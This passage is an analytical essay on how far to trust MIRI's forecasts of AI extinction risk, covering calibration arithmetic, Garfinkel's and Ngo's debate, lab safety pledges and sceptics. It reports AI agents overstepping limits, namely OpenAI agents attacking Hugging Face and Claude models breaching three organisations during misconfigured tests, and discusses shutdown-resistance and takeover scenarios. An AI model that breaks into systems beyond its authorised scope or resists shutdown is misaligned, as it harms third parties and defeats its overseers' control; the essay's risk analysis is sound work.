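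A reader could ignore MIRI's arguments in the same way, but superintelligence has no experts comparable to the archaeologists Alexander could rely on, who had spent their careers on the ancient Near East. Among informed people, she would find estimates of AI risk from about 10 per cent to more than 90. She could still keep her own starting estimate, but she would need a reason for it, whether it was high or near zero.

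She can also test whether she is as helpless as Alexander was by reading MIRI's essay, then Boaz Barak's objections, then the replies. If she finds each completely convincing until she reads the next, she should give her impressions very little weight. If she can point to the step where one side goes wrong, she has some ability to judge that step.

Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most subjects, and he is glad that some people never learn this kind of helplessness. They are more likely to fall for cranks, he writes, but only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. He also didn't treat MIRI like Velikovsky, since its book left him worried, though far from certain.

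### Which parts of the critique a reader can check

An informed outsider can check some parts of MIRI's five claims, but she has to judge other parts by analogy or rely on someone's sense of how hard a problem is.

A reader can check most of Claim 1 by looking up the companies' stated aims and the history of Go programs. But she can't infer from Go how quickly AI will pass human scientists and engineers, because a game has fixed rules and an instant result, while an experiment may take months.

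For claim 2, a patient reader can learn how training adjusts a network's numbers and confirm that researchers cannot reliably read a system's goals from those numbers. She can take some of this on trust from Leo Gao and Neel Nanda, whose employers have no financial interest in publicizing how little anyone understands these networks.

It is harder to judge how strange an AI's goals are likely to be. MIRI's main evidence is an analogy with evolution, which is only as good as the similarity between evolution and AI training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that a nation with new weapons will want to use them because a child with a new toy wants to play with it. A reader needs no expertise to list the differences in MIRI's case. Developers choose the training data and can retrain a system that misbehaves, while evolution had no plan for humans and couldn't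 correct them on purpose. AI models also learn from human writing. The reader still needs judgement to decide how much each difference matters.

The most rigorous part of claim 3, and of the whole critique, is MIRI's paper on the off switch. Anyone who knows some algebra can follow it line by line, so its authors' record is irrelevant to whether the result is correct. But the algebra can't show that trained networks resemble the agent in the paper, or that a superintelligence would defeat humanity and leave nobody alive. For those steps, MIRI offers reasons and comparisons instead of proofs.

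A reader needs no expertise to accept that some system would be the first able to overpower humanity, since that part of claim 4 is close to true by definition. Whether developers' methods will still work on that system depends on how much it resembles earlier ones, and neither MIRI nor Barak can point to an example of the transition to it. A reader has to rely on somebody's intuition about this more than about anything else in the critique, so records should count most here.

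She can check claim 5 by reading the companies' published plans and looking at what happened to OpenAI's alignment team. But whether a plan is adequate depends on how hard the problem is, so she also has to judge claims 2 and 4. The proposed halt would need governments to enforce a treaty for decades, and people who study arms control know more about that than MIRI does. Treating expertise in one subject as expertise in another is a fallacy too, and MIRI's record on AI is little guide to whether the treaty would work.

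The parts of the argument that rest on judgement strongly affect the final estimate. Suppose a reader accepts everything she can check and is left with three questions. Would a superintelligence built with current methods pursue goals that nobody chose? Would developers fail to notice or correct this in time? Would everyone die as a result? If she gives each a 95 per cent chance of yes, assuming a yes to the ones before it, the chance of extinction by this route is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it is about 22 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, she would need about 96.5 per cent on each question.

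Two readers could therefore agree on every quotation and every line of algebra and still reach answers that differ by a factor of four. A reader who takes her three figures from MIRI needs to know how well MIRI's confidence has matched events.

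## How much should a mixed forecasting record lower trust in MIRI's judgement?

Ben Garfinkel's June 2022 essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, is the best-known attempt to compare Yudkowsky's confidence with what actually happened. Garfinkel argues that people estimating the risk from AI shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky any more than to another smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He considers Yudkowsky's record of technological forecasting "at best fairly mixed" and sees in it a tendency to express dramatic views too confidently. He still recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and notes that Yudkowsky isn't asking anyone to defer to him. Garfinkel himself put the risk this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

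He gives six examples:

1. In 1999 Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would probably wipe out humanity.
2. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build a superhuman AI, probably by about 2010.
3. In 2008 he was confident that AI would leap ahead suddenly, in one place and with little computing power.
4. By the early 2010s he was treating the arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, although they had large gaps.
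5. In the mid-2010s he relied on coherence arguments, which critics later took apart.
6. He has never publicly taken this record into account.

Garfinkel thinks the first two are fairly clear failures and admits that people can dispute the next three. The 1999 prediction most resembles MIRI's present warning.

### Nanotechnology by 2010

Yudkowsky guessed that machines able to build things atom by atom would arrive "no later than 2010". He reasoned from what laboratories could already do. They could make any DNA sequence and turn it into a protein, and their instruments could place single atoms and had recently made atoms bond. He thought a small amount of information from the future, enough to specify the right protein, would "give us nanotechnology overnight". He remembered a graph of the smallest things people could manipulate, which reached the scale of atoms around 2035, but he thought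 newer instruments were already ahead of it. He believed that Eric Drexler, the leading writer on nanotechnology, now expected the technology in about 2013.

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to be fatal because he thought it was powerful enough to destroy the planet and was virtually certain that people would deliberately misuse it. He believed civilisation would keep changing until it either created a superintelligence or wiped itself out, so he wanted superintelligence to come first. As Garfinkel understands it, this reasoning was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute that became MIRI. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target date for a self-improving AI, and preferred 2005.

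Like MIRI's current case, the 1999 prediction held that a new technology was close, that it would kill everyone by default, and that only one drastic course of action could prevent this. But the 1999 danger came from people misusing a tool, whereas claims 2 and 3 are about a system pursuing its own goals. The remedy then was to build a superintelligence, which MIRI now thinks would kill everyone. The failed prediction is therefore evidence about how far to trust Yudkowsky when he is nearly certain, but it is not evidence against claims 2 to 4.

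Yudkowsky was about 20 when he finished the essay containing this prediction. One commenter thought that bringing it up made no more sense than criticising someone's high-school essay, and listed some foolish beliefs from their own schooldays. The commenter also noted that Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age conclude that an emerging technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years on the problem. He is right that this was not a passing opinion. Another participant added that a prediction remains part of someone's record even after they disavow it.

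Disavowing a prediction matters if the person has learned from it. On this point, Garfinkel's sixth charge is partly unfair. In a dialogue in which he is a character, Yudkowsky quotes his own 1999 prediction of a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, attributing it to "a certain teenaged futurist". He accepts that readers might find this relevant, and writes that the young man at least noticed he was wrong. He also says that almost nobody was putting probabilities on such forecasts at the time. But Garfinkel wanted a more specific account of what the nanotechnology mistake had taught Yudkowsky about predicting extinction from AI, and had not found one.

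### Finding failures by looking for them

Garfinkel had warned readers that there was about a 50 per cent chance he would want to correct something in the essay. After a long argument in the comments, he posted several corrections.

Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't properly supported his essay's central claim. Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone, and he developed many of the early arguments. These are good reasons to give his estimates extra weight, and Garfinkel never worked out whether the forecasting failures cancel them. Garfinkel said he should either have argued this properly or have presented the essay as "some evidence about the reliability" of Yudkowsky's estimates.

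Garfinkel also explained where the examples had come from, since he had called them cherry-picked in the essay without saying how he picked them. A few years earlier, he had read through old papers, blog posts and mailing lists. He came away thinking that one dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and that the older beliefs had turned out wrong. He first meant to argue this, but realised he couldn't show that these were the main beliefs, so he dropped the larger claim and kept the examples that came to mind.

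The claim he dropped affects how damaging the examples are. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person makes 20 independent predictions, each at 90 per cent. The chance that at least two fail is

1 − 0.9²⁰ − 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.61

A critic looking for two failures would therefore probably find them, even though the person's probabilities were exactly right. If the person made only four such predictions, the chance of two or more failures would be about 5 per cent. So two clear failures count heavily against Yudkowsky if he has made only about four big predictions in his career, and hardly at all if he has made dozens. Garfinkel's reading suggested something like the first case. He may well be right, but a list of bad examples can't establish that.

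Garfinkel would also narrow his third and fourth points. He now argues that it was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast takeoff, because its supporters hadn't yet dealt with many possible arguments for a slow one. He doesn't claim that experts today agree a fast takeoff won't happen.

The fifth example might have to be dropped, because Rohin Shah and another commenter pointed out a more favourable reading of Yudkowsky's coherence arguments. The other commenter says that Yudkowsky never thought the theorem was enough by itself, and that his argument rests mainly on competition and economic efficiency. If so, MIRI's record loses its clearest case of a convincing argument that failed, and Yudkowsky's fault was closer to letting newcomers misunderstand him.

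Garfinkel stands by the rest, and still thinks the record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also thinks many people defer to Yudkowsky, and cites the stir over the "death with dignity" post, which contained no substantial new argument. If Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk from AI is too high, Garfinkel expects this deference to do harm. People may neglect other dangers or despair for no reason, and there is a small chance that someone who expects to die soon will do something dramatic and harmful.

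### Original ideas and reliable probabilities

The main reply came from Richard Ngo, whose criticism of coherence arguments Garfinkel had cited with approval. In the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ngo called it "transparently false" that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than any other thoughtful person. He considers Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject. He argued that other people in the field have cleaner records mostly because they never made big claims, often because they lacked the early insights to make them. He thinks a mixed track record is unavoidable in groundbreaking work, which he distinguishes from forecasting the weather.

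Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But there are far more possible ideas about the future of AI than anyone can examine, so he thinks people should defer mainly on which ideas and arguments to take seriously, and less on exact probabilities. He also counted it strongly in Yudkowsky's favour that effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. That shift is weaker evidence if Yudkowsky's own writing caused it, as with the followers of Goldman's guru.

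Garfinkel replied that Ngo had answered a different question, because someone can be unusually original without being unusually good at assigning probabilities. For example, the first person to take seriously the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. A pioneer has had more time to think, but may be attached to the theory, and may have adopted it early by being confident before the evidence justified it. People who were persuaded later have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel cited Holden Karnofsky, who publicly dismissed much of the institute's case, later took the risk seriously, and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong.

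Garfinkel also thought the community had already settled that AI risk deserved attention. The remaining question was how large the risk is, and it matters a great deal whether it is 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

Shah, who sided with Garfinkel on this point, gave an example from charitable funding. Preventing an engineered pandemic from wiping out humanity helps in the long run only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. Such work keeps 95 per cent of its value if the risk from AI is 5 per cent, but only 1 per cent if the risk is 99 per cent. A funder who couldn't choose between these two estimates would be unsure of the work's value by a factor of 95.

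Ngo answered that nobody should copy single numbers out of someone else's worldview. He explained this more fully the next month in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022). He proposed that a person give each worldview a share of her resources and use that worldview to decide how to spend them. He gave Yudkowsky's about 15 or 20 per cent. These decisions often don't depend much on the exact probabilities, since someone who thinks a technology has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within ten years will probably recommend working on its safety, and so will someone who says 90. Shah thought this reasonable but pointed out that the shares still matter, since cutting a worldview's share from 50 per cent to 30 moves a fifth of the person's resources.

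Ngo's approach suits a researcher who is choosing what to study, or a foundation that can fund several things at once. It suits claim 5 less well, because a government can't split its resources between banning the development of superintelligence and permitting it. The estimated probability of extinction also matters more when the remedy is dangerous. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres that had a real chance of producing a superintelligence. An attack with a 10 per cent chance of starting a catastrophic war might seem worthwhile to someone who puts the probability of extinction at 98 per cent, but reckless to someone who puts it at 5 per cent.

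MIRI's record of advice is not clearly better than its record of predictions, though Ngo recommends judging it by the advice. He thinks the main effect of Yudkowsky's advice was that people began technical work on alignment much earlier, which he calls robustly good. But the advice in 2000 was to build a self-improving AI within ten years, and Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the institute's later warnings helped inspire the companies it now opposes. Shah doubted that anyone could sensibly assess Yudkowsky's past advice, and thought his stated beliefs were at least easier to check.

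### Taking the claims one at a time

Garfinkel and Ngo both recommended a different way of assessing Yudkowsky. Paul Christiano used it that same month in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", his response to "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect disaster. Garfinkel thought Christiano's post was more useful overall than his own.

The newsletter Future Matters summarises both lists. Christiano agrees that AI systems capable of catastrophe could arrive soon and without warning, and that humanity has often failed to coordinate on easier problems. He also agrees that much safety research isn't aimed at the important problems, and that no existing approach would work without a lot more testing and improvement. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how bleak the prospects are. He thinks Yudkowsky misunderstands how research makes progress, and moves too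 readily from "pessimism about solving problems easily to pessimism about solving problems at all". He also finds many of Yudkowsky's claims overconfident and thinks Yudkowsky doesn't engage productively with people who disagree.

Sorting the claims this way shows where a discount would matter. Christiano had argued with Yudkowsky for years, so he wouldn't accept a claim merely because Yudkowsky made it. His agreement that existing methods aren't good enough gives a reader who trusts him a reason, independent of the nanotechnology prediction, to believe this part of claim 5. Ngo goes further and treats the list of agreements as a tribute to Yudkowsky's record, because he expects many other alignment researchers to accept it too.

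The record matters more for the disagreements. Predicting whether researchers will find solutions after several failed attempts requires judging how a field develops, and Yudkowsky has repeatedly been wrong about that. But the misjudgements about his small team in 2001 and MIRI's private research in 2018 were optimistic, so they make his judgement less informative without showing that he is too gloomy about other people's work.

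### What a fair score would need

A proper score, rather than a list of bad examples, would require collecting all of Yudkowsky's predictions or choosing a sample by a rule fixed in advance. This is hard because he has written so much and so much of it is ambiguous. For example, the 2010 date in *The Plan to Singularity* was a target, and he wrote there that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting its course. His 2001 forecast of a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020 came with the caveat that it was "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels", which Garfinkel's essay leaves out. Yudkowsky attached no percentage to that range, and one defender thought it read more like a 70 per cent interval than a 90 per cent one.

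That omission makes a large difference to any score. Suppose a rival had given nanotechnology by 2010 a 20 per cent chance, and so had given the actual outcome, no nanotechnology, 80 per cent. If Yudkowsky's "no later than 2010" meant 90 per cent, he gave the actual outcome 10 per cent, and the rival gave it eight times as much. If he meant 99 per cent, he gave it 1 per cent, and the rival gave it 80 times as much. In the units of the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky lost to the rival by either 3 bits or 6.3, and he didn't write anything that settles which. He has since explained that he avoids naming years, or turning his intuitions about timing into probabilities, because he fears the numbers would be worse than the intuitions. That may be good for his thinking, but it makes his forecasts very hard to score.

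MIRI's forecasts have to be compared with those of people who were predicting the same things at the same time. Other forecasters did poorly at predicting when AI will arrive. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* analyses 95 such predictions from a database that two researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had assembled from the literature. The experts' predictions disagreed wildly with one another, and looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. The analysis also supports the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Yudkowsky's early dates for AI were therefore a common kind of mistake. Expecting nanotechnology to cause extinction by default was much less common, so other people's poor forecasts don't excuse it.

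A score should also credit people for being early. Ngo is right that a simple count of errors rewards someone who says nothing for twenty years. One solution is to score everyone on the same questions, and to treat anyone who stayed silent as having held the usual opinion of the time. Suppose one question from 2005 was whether leading AI researchers would be warning of human extinction by 2025. Yudkowsky would probably have given this a higher probability than most of the field, so his score should rise. But the increase needs adjusting because his own writing helped persuade people to give those warnings.

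Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin did a large exercise of this general kind for three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They put the writers' predictions in a table and offered readers $5 for each entry that reader feedback led them to change. Karnofsky concluded from their report that Asimov looked quite impressive, Clarke looked fairly solid, and Heinlein looked unserious and inaccurate.

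The best-known assessments of Yudkowsky fall well short of this. Garfinkel didn't want to spend the time on a thorough accounting. The review of the 2008 debate with Hanson covers a single exchange, and the grades Mowshowitz got from language models are too unreliable to use. In July 2022 Future Matters suspected that a systematic study would bear out Garfinkel's conclusion, though it found some of the objections to his method plausible. That suspicion is reasonable, but it is a guess about what such a study would find.

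### Whose probabilities are they?

Readers need to know what probability of disaster MIRI has given before they correct it. Garfinkel took Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" announcement to mean virtually 100 per cent. Shah used 99.99 per cent in the discussion, but he had that figure second-hand and became less sure of it when someone else doubted it. MIRI's published figure is its research leadership's "upward of 90%". That figure has no date and applies only if governments don't intervene aggressively and soon.

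In October 2026, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* asked Soares on a podcast whether he thought there was more than a 50 per cent chance that humans wouldn't be around in ten years. According to Gioino, Soares said it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". This isn't a retreat from the published figure of 90 per cent, because it covers only ten years and includes the chance that governments step in, which the published figure does not. Thompson's question also supplied the number, so the answer gives a minimum rather than Soares's best estimate.

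Much of Soares's figure is a forecast about timing. Suppose he thinks that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone 95 per cent of the time. To reach 50 per cent within the decade, he must also think there is at least a 53 per cent chance (0.5/0.95) that somebody builds one in that time. Yudkowsky's early record on dates for AI is bad, but Soares didn't join MIRI until 2014, so what Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 or 2001 is a much weaker reason to discount Soares's forecasts than Yudkowsky's. Soares hasn't paid into his retirement account for about a decade, which shows that he is sincere but not that he is well calibrated.

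Soares's forecast does have a date, so people can check it if he turns out to be wrong. He gave humanity at most a 50 per cent chance of surviving to 2036. If humanity does survive, that will be only weak evidence against his judgement. Someone who put the risk at 5 per cent will have given survival a probability of 95 per cent, which is about twice the probability given by someone who said exactly 50.

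### Correcting an overconfident number

A reader who thinks MIRI is overconfident could adjust its estimate instead of ignoring it. One common way is to shrink the log-odds, which are the logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 98 per cent is odds of 49 to 1. Halving the log-odds means taking the square root of the odds, which gives 7 to 1, or about 88 per cent. Quartering them means taking the fourth root, which gives about 2.6 to 1, or 73 per cent.

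| Stated probability | Log-odds halved | Log-odds quartered |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 63% |
| 98% | 88% | 73% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 91% |

MIRI hasn't published the 98 per cent figure, which stands in here for "upward of 90%". Even the stronger correction leaves a risk far above most other people's estimates. Overconfidence may still matter, though, because the calculation assumes without saying so that every estimate should be pulled towards 50 per cent. If a crank were 98 per cent sure that the world would end on Friday, halving his log-odds would still leave an 88 per cent chance.

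An overconfident estimate should instead move towards whatever the reader would have believed without it. Let s be the log-odds she starts with, m the log-odds MIRI gives, and c a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much she trusts MIRI's confidence. Her new log-odds are

s + c × (m − s)

If a reader starts at 5 per cent and MIRI says 98 per cent, she can combine the two estimates by taking a weighted average of their log-odds. She moves to about 62 per cent if she gives MIRI's estimate a weight of a half, and to about 23 per cent if she gives it a quarter. With a weight of zero she stays at 5 per cent, and no weight between zero and one takes her lower.

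Ngo used a cruder correction in the discussion with Shah. He imagined that Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, so that 90 per cent became 45. This correction reduces 98 per cent to 49, while halving the log-odds reduces it to 88. The result also depends on which numbers a reader corrects. If the three questions about goals, correction and extinction are each given 95 per cent, the combined figure is 86 per cent. Halving the log-odds of that combined figure gives 71 per cent, while halving them for each question before multiplying gives 54.

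Nobody knows the right value of c for MIRI. Estimating it would require many predictions with stated probabilities and known results. Suppose one forecaster's 90 per cent predictions come true 90 per cent of the time, and another's come true 75 per cent of the time. Even to tell these two apart, it would take about 32 independent predictions from the second forecaster, on average, before the evidence favoured the 75 per cent rate over the 90 per cent rate by 20 to 1. Garfinkel offers two clear failures with no stated probabilities, and he chose them because they were failures. The Olympiad bet had a stated probability, but it was one prediction, and Yudkowsky did better than his opponent.

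Even 32 results might not transfer. Someone could be overconfident about dates but well calibrated about whether a safety method will work, or could have improved a lot since the age of 20. Ngo also pointed out that people mean different things by their probabilities. Some report what their own arguments suggest, while others first adjust for the fact that intelligent people disagree with them. If Yudkowsky does the first and his critics do the second, he will look more overconfident than they do even if his reasoning is just as good. A reader who wants to allow for disagreement would then have to adjust his probabilities herself, and c would partly measure that adjustment.

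Halving the log-odds also raises low estimates. If someone equally overconfident puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, the corrected figure is about 3 per cent.

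## Do the labs and the sceptics have better records?

People who put the risk at 0.1 per cent have track records too, and so do the companies that MIRI criticises. A reader who marks down only MIRI for its mistakes will get a lopsided answer. Suppose she starts at 5 per cent, hears 98 per cent from MIRI and 0.1 per cent from a sceptic, and extends the earlier formula for log-odds to two speakers:

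s + c₁ × (m₁ − s) + c₂ × (m₂ − s)

If she gives MIRI and the sceptic a weight of 0.2 each, her estimate ends at 8.6 per cent. If she then reads about Yudkowsky's failed forecasts and halves MIRI's weight, her estimate drops to 4.5 per cent, lower than where it began. But if the sceptic's record is just as poor and she halves both weights, her estimate ends at 6.6 per cent.

### What the companies got right

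The companies' best claim to be believed is that they bet on deep learning early and won. In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how badly language models predict the next piece of a text. They found that this error, or loss, L, falls steadily as the number of adjustable values in the network, N, goes up:

L ∝ N^(−0.076)

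A model ten times bigger therefore has a loss about 16 per cent lower, provided it has enough data and computing power. This pattern held across models whose sizes differed by a factor of more than a million. It gave companies a reason to pay for models far bigger than any they had tried, and those models were much more capable.

The companies also worked out how to turn a program that predicts text into a useful assistant. People write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then rank several of the model's answers, and a second network learns to predict their rankings. Further training pushes the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times bigger. Daniel Dewey guessed in 2017 that this kind of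 research was more promising than MIRI's, and he was right for the systems built since then.

These successes are good reasons to trust the companies over MIRI on what the next model will be able to do, but weaker reasons to trust them on danger, where their forecasts are fewer and harder to score. MIRI quotes a 2024 interview in which Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, said that the third of his company's AI Safety Levels "could easily happen this year or next year". These levels are sets of precautions for increasingly dangerous models. Anthropic adopted the third level for a new model in May 2025, so he was right about the date. But Anthropic itself decides when to move up a level, and it took this step as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed it.

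The companies know their own systems better than any outsider does, but they don't always notice what those systems are doing. The journalist Jesse Singal writes in *Will AI Kill You?* that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some of them as early as April. Anadolu Agency reports in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this. Still, the mistake was an ordinary error in test setup, and it counts against any plan that relies on developers to contain a dangerous model while they study it.

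### Promises to stop

A company's safety plan usually includes a promise to hold back if its models become too dangerous. Claim 5 is partly about whether such plans are adequate, so the companies' record of keeping promises is directly relevant.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

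PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

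Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with safety roadmaps, risk reports and outside reviewers. It also separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic announced the change openly and gave its reasons. But the old pledge mattered only if keeping it would require a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew it to avoid that sacrifice.

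Anthropic's reasoning also supports MIRI on one point. Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that if one company took a warning seriously and stopped, another would go ahead. Anthropic now gives much the same argument for not promising to stop.

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It was also delaying the training of its latest model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The pause is better evidence of the company's intentions than any policy document, because it costs money. But Anthropic can end it whenever it likes, and it came after OpenAI had shelved a release of its own, so it doesn't show what Anthropic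 would do while a rival pulled ahead.

OpenAI's record is no better than MIRI's. When it set up its alignment team in July 2023, it aimed to solve the core technical problems of alignment within four years and promised the work a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share.

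### Who gains from saying what

When the heads of AI companies began calling for a slowdown in September 2026, many people suspected a trick. The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026) lists several possible motives: to escape a ruinously expensive race, to form a cartel with regulators on its side, or to forestall outside regulation.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls such stories clearly false. He argues that researchers with no company to promote are just as worried, and that some people have risked or given up money to give the same warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, a refusal that could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Alexander also notes that Amodei was discussing the danger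 in 2013, before either company existed.

Alexander makes a good case that the fear is sincere. But sincere people can still have interests that distort their judgement, and at an AI company most of these favour continuing. An employee whose shares are worth millions has a reason to believe that the next model will be safe enough. This is a reason to discount a company's reassurances more than its warnings. The same goes for outsiders with a stake in the industry. Singal objects to treating Jensen Huang as a neutral voice of calm, because Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, says he isn't worried, but he also has a stake because he runs a $3 billion AI company.

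MIRI also has an interest in defending its position, because it depends on donations from people who fear extinction, and some of them would presumably give less if it announced that the risk was 10 per cent. The sums are tiny by the AI industry's standards, so reputation is probably the stronger incentive. Yudkowsky has given this warning for more than twenty years and co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he would look foolish if he took it back.

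MIRI told its donors in 2020 that its main research programme had largely failed, which counts in its favour. But this was easier to admit than a lower risk would have been, because a failed attempt at alignment makes MIRI's warnings seem more urgent. Readers have no comparable evidence that MIRI would report good news about the risk itself.

### The sceptics

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, is among the best-known people who think the fear of extinction is exaggerated. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considers such debates a spectator sport, but he maintained that most doomsday scenarios are preposterous. One of his arguments is that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. He thinks of an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well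 and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting.

Alexander replied later that month by going through Pinker's earlier statements about language models. By his account, Pinker had doubted since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022 Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added one. Alexander predicted that bigger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could answer the question. In 2023 Pinker pointed to models that couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

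Alexander chose these examples to embarrass an opponent, so they have the same weakness as Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's failures. Aaronson, who was on Alexander's side, gives a similar account of 2022 in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, recalling that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Pinker's own concession is better evidence. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist") that he admitted he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect AI companies to release products so recklessly.

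The 2023 doubt is also harder to score than it looks. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, doubling at fairly regular intervals, while Epoch AI's index has risen roughly linearly.

Alexander has a better answer to Pinker's argument about intelligence than a list of old quotations. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on any given test, from grammar to software engineering. If abilities were largely unrelated, we would not expect a model that translated better to program better too. The finding does not show where progress will stop, and Alexander agrees that progress will level off eventually.

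Pinker should be judged the same way as Yudkowsky. Pinker's doubts about language models make him a less reliable guide to how capable AI will become, but they don't refute his objection that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, which is an argument against claim 3. His surprise at the companies' recklessness is more relevant to claim 5, and MIRI was closer to the truth on that point.

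In November, Pinker (2026) turned to Alexander's own forecasts in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He notes that Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, which called 2027 the "modal (most likely) year", and that 2027 was then six weeks away. But in the passage Pinker quotes from the scenario, the AI kills everyone in mid-2030. The most likely year can also be fairly unlikely, and Pinker acknowledges that the authors' median dates were later. If they gave 2027 a 15 per cent chance of being the decisive year and a sceptic gave it 1 per cent, an uneventful 2027 would favour the sceptic by only about 1.2 to 1 (0.99 to 0.85).

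Others besides Pinker have expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, that expert expects it in 2050. The institute's definition is demanding, so the date could still turn out right. Even so, a reader who thinks Yudkowsky always expects things too early shouldn't simply adopt the experts' dates, because the experts seem to expect things too late.

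Some sceptics question the probabilities of extinction that insiders give. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* asks where these figures come from, and endorses Marcus's point that most insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect the catastrophe to come. This is a fair objection to any precise figure for claim 3, which depends on biology and engineering as well as AI. It applies to MIRI, to worried employees of the companies, and to anyone who confidently says 0.1 per cent.

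### Who agrees with MIRI, and about what

MIRI's record would matter less if people with better records had reached the same conclusions. Many prominent people agree with parts of the critique, but usually not the most extreme ones.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI quotes it and points out that the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, then the three most cited living scientists in the field. The statement supports claim 3 insofar as it treats extinction as a real possibility. It gives no probability, and the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't imply that extinction is nearly certain, since few people think that of either. It also doesn't mention how training produces goals, whether tests on weak systems carry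 over to strong ones, or whether AI development should halt. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and their companies continued to build AI.

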